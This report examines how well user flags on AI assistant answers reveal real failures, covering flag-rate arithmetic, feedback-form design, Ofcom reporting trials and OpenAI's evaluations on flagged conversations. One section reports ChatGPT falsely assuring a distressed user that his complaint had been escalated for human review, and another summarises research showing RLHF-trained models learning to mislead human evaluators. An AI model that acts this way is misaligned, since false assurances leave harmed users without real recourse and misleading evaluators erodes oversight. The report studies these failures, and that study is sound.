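# User flags as evidence of failures in deployed AI models

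## How a model's failure becomes a user flag

People who use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can tell the company that an answer was bad by pressing a thumbs-down icon, filling in a report form or writing a comment. A user flag is any deliberate report of this kind. Companies use flags to find faults in their models, compare versions of a model and sometimes train the next one. Flags cost little to collect, and they come from real use, which laboratory tests can only imitate. But users don't flag most failures, and some of the answers they do flag have nothing wrong with them.

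A failure here is an answer that a qualified reviewer would judge false, harmful or useless for the request, whether or not the user objected to it. Recall and precision measure how well user flags match these failures. Recall is the share of failures that users flag, and precision is the share of flags that point to a failure.

### What counts as a flag

The most familiar channel is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. A user can leave a thumbs-down on its own or use it to start a longer report. OpenAI tells users to report a ChatGPT answer inside the product by tapping the thumbs-down, tapping "Select an issue", choosing "Safety or Legal concern" and following the prompts. The company also runs a separate web form for content that may break its terms or the law. Free-text boxes let users describe what went wrong in their own words. Some people would rather complain in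 the chat, and a few participants in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) expected to report serious problems to the chatbot itself. Such a message is a flag if the user means it as a report, though the company may never recognise it as one.

Flags are a form of explicit feedback, which Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, a chapter of Google's design guidebook for AI products, defines as deliberate commentary on the AI's output. The chapter defines implicit feedback as data about user behaviour from the product's logs. Someone who types "No, I meant the 2019 figures" wants a better answer and is not reporting anything, so whoever reads the log afterwards has to infer the dissatisfaction. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts such messages into rephrasings, requests for clarification, and remarks that the model got something wrong,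 with or without a correction. A bare "that's wrong" counts as a flag only if the user meant it as a report.

Implicit feedback is far more plentiful. When Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations message by message, feedback made up more than half of what users wrote in the later turns. But software has to find it. GPT-4o-mini, when prompted to do so, caught only 36% of the feedback messages in those conversations, and 61% of the messages it picked out were feedback. Much of the feedback also reflects personal taste. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. When they used a model to pick out the complaints that would apply to everyone asking the same question, it selected 47.9%.

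Companies use these terms differently. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the heart reactions that people leave on about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages "implicit signals", although a user has to press on the message and choose the heart. These reactions are explicit feedback by Google's definition, and they are not flags because they express praise. Anyone comparing published rates has to check which kinds of feedback each rate includes.

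Automated flags differ from user flags in that software places them, with no user involved. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists "proactive detection" by classifiers, blocklists and similar tools separately from user reports. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* likewise discusses conversations "flagged for safety review" separately from thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. (Pressing either thumb in Claude makes the company store the whole related conversation for up to five years, so the feedback comes with its context.) An automated flag shows that some content matched a pattern or rule. That content may be the user's own message, and the user may have been happy with the answer.

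### Five steps, each with its losses

Before a failure can become a flag, the user must see the faulty part of the answer, notice the fault, think it worth reporting, find the control and finish the form. Recall is the product of the probabilities of these steps:

recall = P(see | failure) × P(notice | see) × P(decide to report | notice) × P(find the control | decide) × P(finish | find)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor applies only to the failures that passed all the earlier steps, so the formula is exact even when the steps influence one another. A one-tap thumbs-down nearly merges the last two steps, while a web form separates them more.

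Some failures are lost at the first step because users don't read the whole answer closely. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tracked the gaze and mouse movements of 59 paid online workers as they questioned AI models about topics of their choice. On average, the workers paid more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest, and one group barely read the answers at all. They had to rate every answer and spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation, which ordinary users don't have to do.

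How often users notice a failure is harder to measure. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 and asked whether they check what AI tools give them. Of the 890 who gave a usable reply, 75% said they check at least sometimes and 24% said rarely or never. These figures don't show what share of answers people check, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. It is more informative that 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. As Kelley and colleagues point out, that habit fails when all the errors are hard to spot.

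Users who notice a fault often work around it instead of reporting it. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about what they do when a conversation with an assistant goes wrong. "Most of the time, out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it," one said. Others started a new chat, switched to a rival model or did the work themselves. These are sensible ways to get a task done, but none of them creates a flag.

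Usage logs from Google give a rough idea of how many failures users don't flag. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) covers 372 developers who sent about 36,000 messages to the company's internal coding assistant over nine weeks. They rated about 200 turns with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Software that judges the tone of a message found displeasure in about 7% of the messages, or some 2,500. Even if every rating had been a thumbs-down on an answer that drew an annoyed reply, the developers would have flagged fewer than one in ten such answers. Annoyance is only a stand-in for failure, and Nam and colleagues note that a user can be frustrated by a correct answer or satisfied with a subtly wrong one.

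Users may also not realise that they can give feedback, or may not know how. Microsoft's design guidance for AI products lists both among the common pitfalls, and four of the five inexperienced users whom Sharma and colleagues interviewed had not known that feedback was possible. Users who reach a feedback form may still struggle with it, because a text box requires them to put the problem into words. Several of the experienced users interviewed, who came from technology companies and universities, found it hard to explain why an answer was wrong.

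These findings come from different products and different groups of people, so multiplying them would not give a recall figure for any real assistant. But they suggest that several of the factors are well below one, which would make their product small.

### A worked example

In an illustrative case, an assistant gives 100,000 answers, of which 2,000 (2%) are failures. Users see and notice 30% of the failures, or 600. They decide to report 10% of those, or 60, and they find the control and finish the form for half of these, which gives 30 true flags. Users also flag 0.05% of the 98,000 sound answers, perhaps because they misread a correct answer or touched the wrong icon, which adds 49 false flags.

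| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 30 | 1,970 | 2,000 |
| Sound answers | 49 | 97,951 | 98,000 |
| All answers | 79 | 99,921 | 100,000 |

Recall is 30 out of 2,000, or 1.5%. Precision is 30 out of 79, or about 38%. The flag rate, meaning flags divided by all answers shown, is 0.079%. False flags outnumber true ones, even though users very rarely flag a sound answer, because there are 49 sound answers for every failure.

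In this example, a flagged answer has a 38% chance of being a failure, compared with 2% for an answer picked at random, so flagged answers are worth reviewing. The absence of a flag tells a reviewer almost nothing, because the failure rate among unflagged answers is still 1.97%.

If a better form led users to complete every report they decided to make, true flags in the example would double to 60 and recall would reach 3%. An easier form would probably also let more mistaken complaints through, and if those doubled too, precision would stay at 38%. No form could raise recall above 30%, because users never notice the other 70% of the failures.

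### Why the count settles so little

Write p for the share of answers that are failures, r for recall and f for the rate at which users flag sound answers. The expected number of flags among N answers is then

flags = N × [p × r + (1 − p) × f]

The company knows the number of flags and the number of answers, but not p, r or f, and it cannot solve for three unknowns with one equation. Suppose a new version of the model fails twice as often, on 4% of answers, but its failures are more plausible, so users notice 15% of them instead of 30%. Users again submit 30 true flags, along with 48 false ones, so the total falls from 79 to 78 even though failures have doubled.

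Improvement can be nearly as hard to see. If the failure rate falls from 2% to 0.5% and users behave as before, the count drops only to about 57, because most of the flags were false to begin with and those keep coming. Precision falls to about 13%. A team reading the flags would find a larger share of groundless complaints and might well conclude that its users had become less careful, when the model had improved. To tell these cases apart, the company needs information from outside the flags, such as a random sample of all answers that qualified reviewers have checked.

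The count also doesn't show what kinds of failure there are. Say that 400 of the original 2,000 failures are obvious, such as a reply in the wrong language, and 1,600 are subtle, such as a plausible but false date. Users notice 90% of the obvious failures and 15% of the subtle ones, which makes 600 as before. If they report both kinds equally often, 18 true flags point to obvious failures and 12 to subtle ones. Obvious failures are then a fifth of all failures but three fifths of the true flags, so a team that first fixes whatever gets the most flags will start with the less common kind. This is selection bias, which arises when the observed cases differ systematically from the unobserved ones. More data won't correct it, because ten times the traffic would bring 180 flags for obvious failures and 120 for subtle ones, the same proportion. Differences between users who report and those who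 don't can also cause bias. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with Claude, cautions that people who press the thumbs buttons are a self-selected group.

Crawford and Gillespie (2014) described a related problem with social media in *What is a flag for?*, where they called the flag "a thin form of communication". On the short-video service Vine, users could report a video with one tap but could not give a reason or say how serious the matter was. YouTube offered menus and submenus, but they followed the company's own categories of bad content. Several Facebook users flagged a picture of two men kissing, a still from a British soap opera, as graphic sexual content, so their objection to a gay kiss arrived under the same label as a complaint about pornography. Facebook took the picture down and later restored it with an apology.

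Crawford and Gillespie found the absence of a flag just as hard to interpret. A viewer who did not flag a video might have approved of it, been offended but not bothered to flag it, not known that the flag was meant for people like them, or doubted that flagging would make any difference. Most of these possibilities correspond to a step at which a model's failure can go unflagged.

A faulty answer from an AI assistant is more likely to go unflagged than a faulty public post on social media, because the answer usually has one reader, while many people see the post and any of them can flag it. If each of 200 viewers independently had a 1.5% chance of flagging a post, it would get at least one flag about 95% of the time. At the same rate, a failure that happened in only one conversation would have a 1.5% chance of being flagged. A fault that recurs across hundreds of conversations will probably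 be flagged at least once.

A single downvote can stand for many different complaints. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports on a public website where an AI system comments on research papers. Of 27,587 comments shown to users, 283, or 1.0%, received a downvote. A language model then assigned each downvote a likely reason, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The model attributed 38.5% of the downvotes to comments that raised nonexistent problems, 17.3% to trivial comments, 15.2% to demands for unreasonable detail, 6.4% to errors in reading the file, and 22.3% to authors dismissing correct comments. The precision of these downvotes is 38.5% if only nonexistent problems count as failures, and 71% if trivial and over-demanding comments count too. Their recall is unknown because no expert established how many of the 27,304 comments without a downvote were also wrong.

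## How the report button is built and who uses it

A company decides where to put the feedback button, what to ask on the form and whether to reply. These choices affect how many people complete a report and which problems they report, though the company can do little about faults that users never notice.

### Thumbs, flags and menus

Some AI products have no feedback button. Alisa Frik, Julia Bernd and two co-authors from eBay inspected 40 products with generative AI features, most of them widely used, for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*. As of March 2025, eight had no dedicated way to give feedback on the AI, including Yelp's AI assistant and eBay's own background generator. The other 32 did have one, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the AI summaries in Google Search.

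Frik and colleagues then asked 24 people at eBay, including designers, engineers and legal and privacy specialists, to judge the feedback tools of 12 products. Each person watched recordings of three tools in use and rated them on 11 criteria, such as how easy the button was to find. Finally, 13 eBay buyers and sellers tried a prototype in one-hour video interviews. The researchers asked them to imagine that an eBay AI feature had given a bad response, such as an inaccurate or offensive one, and to show how they would tell the company. The participants already knew that something was wrong, so the interviews tested only whether they could find the control and fill in the form.

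Participants immediately chose the thumbs buttons when the imagined answer was unhelpful or irrelevant. When the problem seemed more serious, such as a harmful answer, or seemed technical, some at first ignored the thumbs. Many of these people thought the thumbs only recorded a vote and didn't expect them to open a form for explaining the problem. They searched the menus for a way to report it or contact customer support. In a live product, some people would give up and others would write to a different team. A company that counts only thumbs-downs could then see many complaints about unhelpful answers and few about harmful ones, regardless of how common each problem is.

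When Frik and colleagues put a flag icon next to the thumbs, some participants couldn't tell how it differed from a thumbs-down. Both icons express disapproval, and neither shows which problems it is for. The researchers recommend keeping the thumbs as the main route and adding a separate "Report a problem" option in a menu, where some participants with serious scenarios had looked.

After a thumbs-down, many products offer a list of reasons. Every list that Frik and colleagues examined covered quality problems such as irrelevance, inaccuracy or tone. Only some covered harm, bias or offensive content, and some of those put such options on a lower level of the menu. A user who sees only "inaccurate" and "irrelevant" may conclude that the company doesn't want to hear about a racist answer. Another user may pick the nearest option, and the company will misclassify the complaint. Frik and colleagues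 plausibly expect such lists to lead to under-reporting, but they did not count the reports that different lists produce.

Adding a category helps only if users understand it. Some participants were unsure what "Stereotyping or bias" could mean on a shopping site, and those who chose it also chose "Offensive or inappropriate". Most took "unsafe" to mean physical danger and did not think of harassment. Participants also doubted that they could judge whether something broke copyright or privacy law. Frik and colleagues suggest merging the three options for bias, offence and harm into two, "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful". This would make the form easier to use, but the company could no longer count complaints about bias separately.

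Participants also disagreed about whether the thumbs rated an individual item or the whole feature, even when the feature produced only one item. A thumbs-down under a sound answer may therefore be a fair complaint about the product, although anyone checking the answer would call the flag false. Most participants either thought they could pick only one reason or weren't sure whether they could pick more, so the count for each reason may leave out problems that users considered secondary.

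Flag rates can differ between devices because the report form is easier to reach on some than on others. Phone users typically had to take more steps to reach it, and sometimes had to press and hold the answer to find the option. A few products accepted feedback on their websites but not in their mobile versions. If phone users flag less often, a company should check the layout before concluding that they get better answers.

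Companies asked for complaints more readily than for praise, so some praise can be recorded as complaints. In *CHATGPT-4o VERY POSITIVE FEEDBACK*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, someone who wanted to compliment ChatGPT found that the comment box opened only after a thumbs-down, and sent a deliberately bad prompt to reach it. This is one person's account, but it shows how a downvote can come from a satisfied user.

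Frik and colleagues advise companies to put high-contrast thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons directly below the answer, with a bold label such as "Share feedback", and to use the same form on phones and computers. A thumbs-down should open an optional text box and a list of six to eight reasons, ending with "Other", from which users can pick several. They advise keeping the harm and bias options even if few people choose them. Users should be able to send the vote without an explanation, because someone who thinks one is required may close the form and send nothing. The company should also explain what data goes with the report and who will see it, and give users a few seconds to withdraw it.

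The evidence behind this advice is narrow. The researchers looked only at free services available in English and did not try to estimate how common each design problem is. All the evaluators worked for eBay, and all the interview participants used it. eBay also funded the research and edited the manuscript to keep confidential information out. To limit bias, the outside researchers planned, ran and analysed the interviews without their eBay colleagues. Interviews with 13 people can show that a misunderstanding occurs, but not how often. Nobody tested whether the recommended form brings in more flags or more accurate ones.

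### Experiments with a more visible button

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has measured the effect of such design changes on a different kind of product. *Ofcom online trials* (Ratajczak, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 2,400 UK adults used an imitation video-sharing site in January 2022. Each person saw three short neutral videos, such as a pancake recipe, and three short videos that were legal but potentially harmful, such as misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the site.

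| Version of the site | People who reported at least one harmful video | Reports of neutral videos |
|---|---|---|
| Report option inside a menu | 2% | 2 |
| Visible flag icon | 6% | 2 |
| Visible flag icon, plus a prompt | 22% | 2 |
| Visible flag icon, prompt and simpler categories | 21% | 12 |

The prompt appeared when someone disliked a video or commented on it, and asked whether they also wanted to report it. It worked because many people had already objected in an easier way. According to Ofcom's *Nudging users to report potentially harmful online content* (2023), up to 27% of participants clicked "dislike" on the harmful videos. The thumbs-down in an AI assistant is similarly easy, so a company could ask users who press it whether the answer was harmful as well as unhelpful. The trial is a reason to test that question, though people may respond differently to a chatbot's answer than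 to a stranger's video.

Even with the prompt, people did not report most of the harmful videos they saw. The roughly 600 people in that group each saw three harmful videos, which gave them about 1,800 chances to report one. The published percentages imply that they filed about 220 reports, so recall was about 12%.

The effect of the extra reports on precision is less certain. The Ofcom article states that accuracy did not fall, but Ratajczak and colleagues declined to compare the groups on this point because reports of neutral videos were so rare. Small differences would matter a great deal in an assistant, where sound answers far outnumber failures. In the group with the prompt, people reported about 0.1% of the neutral videos they saw. If an assistant's users behaved the same way, and 2,000 of its 100,000 answers were failures, they would flag about 247 failures and 109 sound answers,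 for a precision of 69%. In the group with simpler categories, people reported about 0.7% of the neutral videos. At that rate, users would flag about 260 failures and 653 sound answers, for a precision of 28%. The gap between these two results is based on ten reports and may be due to chance. The trial also gave participants little reason to file the prank reports that real products attract.

Simpler categories did not increase the number of reports, but they seem to have helped people describe the problem. After the main experiment, the researchers asked everyone to report one more video, which showed children fighting. Their statistical model implies that about 12% of those with the report option in a menu filed a report under a suitable category, compared with 22% of those with the prompt and 48% of those with the simpler categories. Part of the gain may come from having fewer options,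 which makes a careless choice more likely to be right.

The conditions favoured reporting because participants had read a warning that they might see harmful content and had practised using the site's buttons. Ofcom cautions that some may have reported videos because they thought the researchers wanted them to, and that a prompt may lose its effect when people see it every day. Even under these conditions, only 2% reported anything through the menu.

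Teaching people to use the controls also raised reporting. Ofcom's *Boosting users' safety online* (2023) describes a later trial on a similar imitation site. In that trial, 4% of people who saw no tutorial reported potentially harmful content, compared with 9% of those who saw a page of annotated images, 16% of those who watched a video and 23% of those who practised each feature in an interactive guide. Reports of neutral videos did not increase. An AI company could offer new users a similar guide, but the trial did not measure how long the effect lasts.

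### Who flags, and why

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) gives a partial picture of who sends feedback. It analyses replies from 526 ChatGPT users surveyed in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's launch. Of these, 76.0% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 62.9% had said whether a regenerated answer was better than the original, and 29.0% had written a comment.

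These percentages don't apply to ChatGPT users in general. Cooper and Zafiroglu advertised the survey on their own social media accounts, on forums for AI developers and on a Discord server for ChatGPT enthusiasts. They found other respondents through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and chose whom to invite after asking about chatbot use and feedback. This favoured the kind of people they wanted to study. More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35, 63.1% were men, and 21.3% had worked in AI or data science. They were also early adopters, since surveys from that spring found that only about 15% of US adults had tried ChatGPT.

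The respondents may have overstated how often they give feedback, too. Of the 400 who had used the thumbs, 53.3% said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. The Google developers whose logs Nam and colleagues studied rated fewer than one exchange in a hundred. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because someone who rates one answer in a long session counts in the survey as having given feedback that time. But a survey of people who remember giving feedback is a poor guide to a product's flag rate. Ofcom's figures on harmful content raise the same doubt about self-reports. Two in ten people told the regulator they had reported the last harmful item they came across, ten times the share who reported anything in the trial when the option was in a menu. The trial used fairly mild videos, which may explain part of the difference.

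Cooper and Zafiroglu asked the 152 respondents who had written comments why they wrote their most recent one. A motive scored one point for each respondent who selected it and two for each who named it as the main one. Contributing to AI development scored 159, followed by comments about a particular use (94), technical faults (74) and suggestions for new features (73). Social or ethical concern scored 32, the lowest of the listed motives.

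Cooper and Zafiroglu think the interface leads users to see their role as improving the model's performance. Another possible explanation is that respondents, most of whom used ChatGPT to answer questions and draft text, simply met more wrong or clumsy answers than unethical ones. ChatGPT's comment form at the time also had a checkbox for harmful answers, so the company did ask about harm. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a company that reads such comments will learn much more about poor performance than about social harm.

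Among the 78 respondents who had never used any of ChatGPT's feedback features, 27 did not know the features existed and another seven were unsure how to use them. Twenty-one lacked the time or interest, and 17 were satisfied and saw no need. Only one said that feedback would not lead to improvements. For this group, a more visible button or a short tutorial would address a more common obstacle than doubt that the company acts on feedback.

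Doubts about whether anyone reads feedback may still matter to people who have already sent some. Only 17 of the 152 people who wrote comments reported hearing back from OpenAI, although 15 of those 17 were satisfied with the reply. Some of eBay's participants also doubted that its staff would read reports or fix the problems. A thank-you message can reassure such users even if nothing else changes. Lisbon Council's *Outcomes of Reporting Harmful Content Among 11-17-Year-Olds* charts Ofcom data from 2025 on what happened after British children reported harmful content. After new safety rules took effect, platforms were more than twice as likely to tell children that they would look into a report, but they removed less of the reported content. Some of those reports may have been unfounded, but a rise in acknowledgements is still weak evidence that a company is acting on complaints.

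Cooper and Zafiroglu also tested 40 pairs of variables for links between users' backgrounds and their feedback, correcting for the number of tests. They found no significant link between using the thumbs and age, gender, region or experience with AI. People who used ChatGPT more often were somewhat more likely to use the thumbs. Those who had worked with AI tools before were more likely to write comments, and commenting also varied by region. These links were modest, with Cramér's V between 0.15 and 0.19 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

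If the pattern holds more widely, votes come from a broader group than comments do. This would affect which failures a company understands, because people familiar with AI would supply more than their share of the explanations, while faults that puzzle beginners would appear as votes without comments or not at all. A company can check for this by comparing the accounts that send comments with all active accounts, for example on how long and how often people have used the product.

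The survey is no guide to older users or children, because it had only 12 respondents aged 55 or over and excluded children. Ofcom's *Using behavioural insights to engage children with user support materials* describes children as having very low awareness of online safety features such as report buttons, or little motivation to use them. That finding concerns online services in general, but it is a reason not to treat a lack of flags from young users as a sign that an assistant suits them.

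There is even less evidence on language. Cooper and Zafiroglu required Prolific participants to be fluent in English, and Frik and colleagues interviewed only fluent English speakers. In the ChatGPT survey, 22.7% of respondents reported some barrier to using the product or giving feedback, most commonly language and poor internet connections. Anyone who skipped the survey because they struggled with English would have added to that figure. A company that serves many countries should therefore compare flag rates within each language over time. If it compares them between languages, it may mistake differences in how people use the form for differences in answer quality.

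### When ChatGPT promised to pass on a complaint

In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, describes what happened when ChatGPT user Allan Brooks tried to use the chat itself to report a serious problem. Adler drew on more than a million words of conversation between Brooks and ChatGPT. Over nearly a month in the spring of 2025, ChatGPT had persuaded Brooks that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him.

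When Brooks realised that none of it was true, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally". When Brooks asked whether this was true, ChatGPT assured him that his expressions of distress had set off an automatic alert and that it had triggered another itself. A few hours later he asked for an update, and ChatGPT told him the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident.

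ChatGPT had falsely assured Brooks that his complaint was under review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the model cannot send a conversation for human review or see whether the company's systems have flagged it. Brooks had flagged a serious failure, but ChatGPT could not pass his report on. The false assurance made matters worse, because a user who believes a complaint is already under review has no reason to look for the real form.

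Brooks was suspicious enough to write to OpenAI's support team as well, describing severe psychological harm and offering the full transcripts. After some automated messages, the team sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and managing what it remembered. When he protested that they had misunderstood, they sent a general explanation of hallucinations and advised him to give problematic answers a thumbs-down. He wrote a third time and attached files of excerpts, but again got no sign that anyone had passed his report to a person who could act on it.

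A thumbs-down would have been a poor way for Brooks to report the harm, because it applies to a single answer and the harm had built up over weeks of conversation. Frik and colleagues found that products rarely let users give feedback on a whole chat. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so automated flags might have caught a problem that no one noticed from his complaints.

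One case cannot show how often models make such promises, but Brooks was not the only user misled. Adler mentions another distressed user who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives, and who later died. In a milder case, ChatGPT told the forum user who sent the deliberately bad prompt that comments go directly to OpenAI's research and engineering teams, a claim it could not check. Adler recommends giving the model an up-to-date list of the product's features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. A company could also have the model show a link to the real report form whenever a user tries to complain in the chat.

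### Rules that require a report channel

Regulators and app stores have begun to require companies to monitor their AI products after release, although few rules specify what users must be able to report. The European Union's AI Act requires post-market monitoring of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must systematically collect and analyse data on them for as long as they are in use. Frik and colleagues suggest that user feedback could help with this monitoring, but a provider might also rely on usage logs, automated tests or reports from business customers. An assistant used for everyday questions generally falls outside the high-risk category.

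An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 also gave companies more time to prepare, postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework also covers AI systems after release, but it is voluntary.

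Google Play, the main app store for Android phones, has a more specific policy, *AI-Generated Content*, which currently covers chatbots and apps that generate images or video. Developers must let users report offensive content without leaving the app, and should use the reports to improve their filtering and moderation. Google announced the reporting requirement on 25 October 2023, to apply from early 2024, according to 9to5Google's *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report offensive content* (2023). In June 2024, Google reminded developers of it and warned that apps that break the policy may be rejected or removed (Google, 2024).

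The rule gives many people a way to report an AI answer, but it guarantees little about what happens next. A report option deep in a menu may satisfy the rule's wording, even though only 2% of Ofcom's participants used one. The policy also mentions only offensive content, so an app can comply without letting users report an answer as false.

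## Confident factual errors that users do not notice

Even a well-placed form for reporting false answers helps only users who suspect an answer is false. Suppose a user asks an assistant when two countries signed a treaty. The user will notice at once if the assistant refuses to reply, shows an error message or answers in the wrong language, but a well-written paragraph with the wrong year looks like a normal answer. Users who know enough about the treaty to spot the mistake rarely need to ask about it.

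A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. For flagging, the main difference between a hallucination and a crash or refusal is that users are less likely to notice the hallucination. Faulty code usually fails when the user runs it, and a wrong opening time becomes obvious when the user finds the place closed, but a wrong date in a school essay may never cause any trouble. Even when users discover an error, they have often closed the conversation days before and would have to find the old answer to flag it. Flags therefore overrepresent errors that users can discover quickly and without help.

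Users who are asked how often an assistant misleads them can count only the errors they found. Al-Sibai, in *GPT-5 Is Making Huge Factual Errors, Users Say*, quotes a ChatGPT user who wondered how often they skip the fact-check and "just accept the wrong information as truth".

### How well people recognise a wrong answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared people's trust in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. Participants read the model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers calculated the model's internal confidence from probabilities that participants did not see.

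Participants who read the models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were correct. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' internal confidence was, so the explanations left out useful information about reliability. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of the explanations to match the internal confidence, both the overestimation and this gap shrank. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A company that lengthens its assistant's answers could therefore receive fewer flags for false statements even if the number of false statements does not fall.

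Readers can become more careful when an AI admits doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from an imitation AI search engine. When the engine's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the engine less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers.

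People may trust a poor medical answer from an AI model as much as a doctor's, which leaves them no reason to flag it. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed 300 participants answers to medical questions, some written by doctors on an online health platform and others by an AI model. Physicians had sorted the AI answers into high and low accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell which answers came from doctors. On average, they rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and they showed a strong tendency to follow potentially harmful advice.

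Training can make the errors harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. Human evaluators had three to ten minutes to check each of the model's answers to questions about long passages and to programming problems. RLHF made the answers more convincing to evaluators but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passage questions and 18.3 points for the programming problems.

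Suppose users catch 60% of wrong answers before such training and 36% after it. If their behaviour is otherwise unchanged, the company will receive 40% fewer true flags from the same number of errors. The models in that experiment are now several generations old, so the size of the effect in current assistants is unknown.

In a later experiment, Kim and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) gave 308 participants questions together with a model's answers, some right and some wrong. Adding an explanation made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. If explanations become more consistent, readers without expertise could therefore lose one of the few clues they have that an answer is wrong.

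None of these experiments measured flagging. Participants judged the answers because the researchers asked them to, while ordinary users read answers for other purposes and so probably notice fewer errors. But users often ask about their own jobs and illnesses, and may know facts about them that a paid participant would not. To measure how often users flag false answers, a company could have experts grade a random sample of real answers and then check which of the false ones users had flagged.

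### How OpenAI tests new models on flagged conversations

OpenAI measures how often its newer models make factual errors in ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models flagged as containing one. It removes identifying details from these conversations. OpenAI publishes a system card, a document describing its safety tests, with each major model, and several of the 2026 cards cover this test in a section titled "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users".

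OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers a fast model for everyday chats, describes the method most fully. An AI grader with web access checks each answer for factual errors. OpenAI then calculates the share of claims that are false and the share of answers that contain at least one false claim. It runs the same test on two other sets of prompts, one representing ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts and the other consisting of difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

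OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds a measure of how often the new model repeats the specific error the user flagged. An answer that corrects a wrong date but invents a quotation would pass this measure but still count as containing an error.

In the text of its cards and announcements, OpenAI compares the results with those of an earlier model. The table draws on the cards, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 Instant, and eWeek's *GPT-5.3 Instant Arrives* for the GPT-5.3 Instant figures. The August results are from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for updated versions of two GPT-5.6 models, the flagship Sol and the smaller Luna. The GPT-6 Astra results are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

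| Model and month of release in 2026 | Compared with | On user-flagged conversations | On high-stakes questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March | Earlier models | Hallucinations down 22.5% with web access, 9.6% without | Down 26.8% with web access, 19.7% without |
| GPT-5.5, April | GPT-5.4 | Claims "23% more likely" to be correct; answers contain an error 3% less often | – |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims |
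| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer errors; repeats flagged errors significantly less often | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates down roughly 60% | Down roughly 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates down roughly 30% | Down over 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors; repeats flagged errors significantly less often | – |

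These percentages can't be combined to measure progress over the year, because some are rates per claim and others are rates per answer, and OpenAI may have changed the conversations between releases. They also depend on how long a model spends reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's gains were largest at very low reasoning settings, so someone who uses higher settings may see less improvement. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed the same pattern when compared with their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

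The result for GPT-5.5 shows how far the two error rates can diverge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the model made more factual claims per answer than GPT-5.4, which used up most of the gain in accuracy. (The phrase "23% more likely to be factually correct" is ambiguous. Read literally, it would mean that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, so OpenAI probably means that the share of false claims fell by 23%.)

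If each claim in an answer has the same chance q of being false, independently of the others, then an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each answer makes ten claims and each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, 40.1% of answers contain an error. If the chance of error falls by 23%, to 3.85%, but the average answer grows to about 12.5 claims, about 38.8% of answers still contain an error. Each claim is more reliable, but a user is almost as likely to receive an answer with an error in it.

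Neither rate is right for every purpose. The rate per answer is more relevant to someone who copies a whole answer into a report, because any error in the answer ends up in the report. Someone who wants a single fact needs to know whether that fact is correct. The rate per claim can hide this, because easy statements that nobody asked for can improve a model's average.

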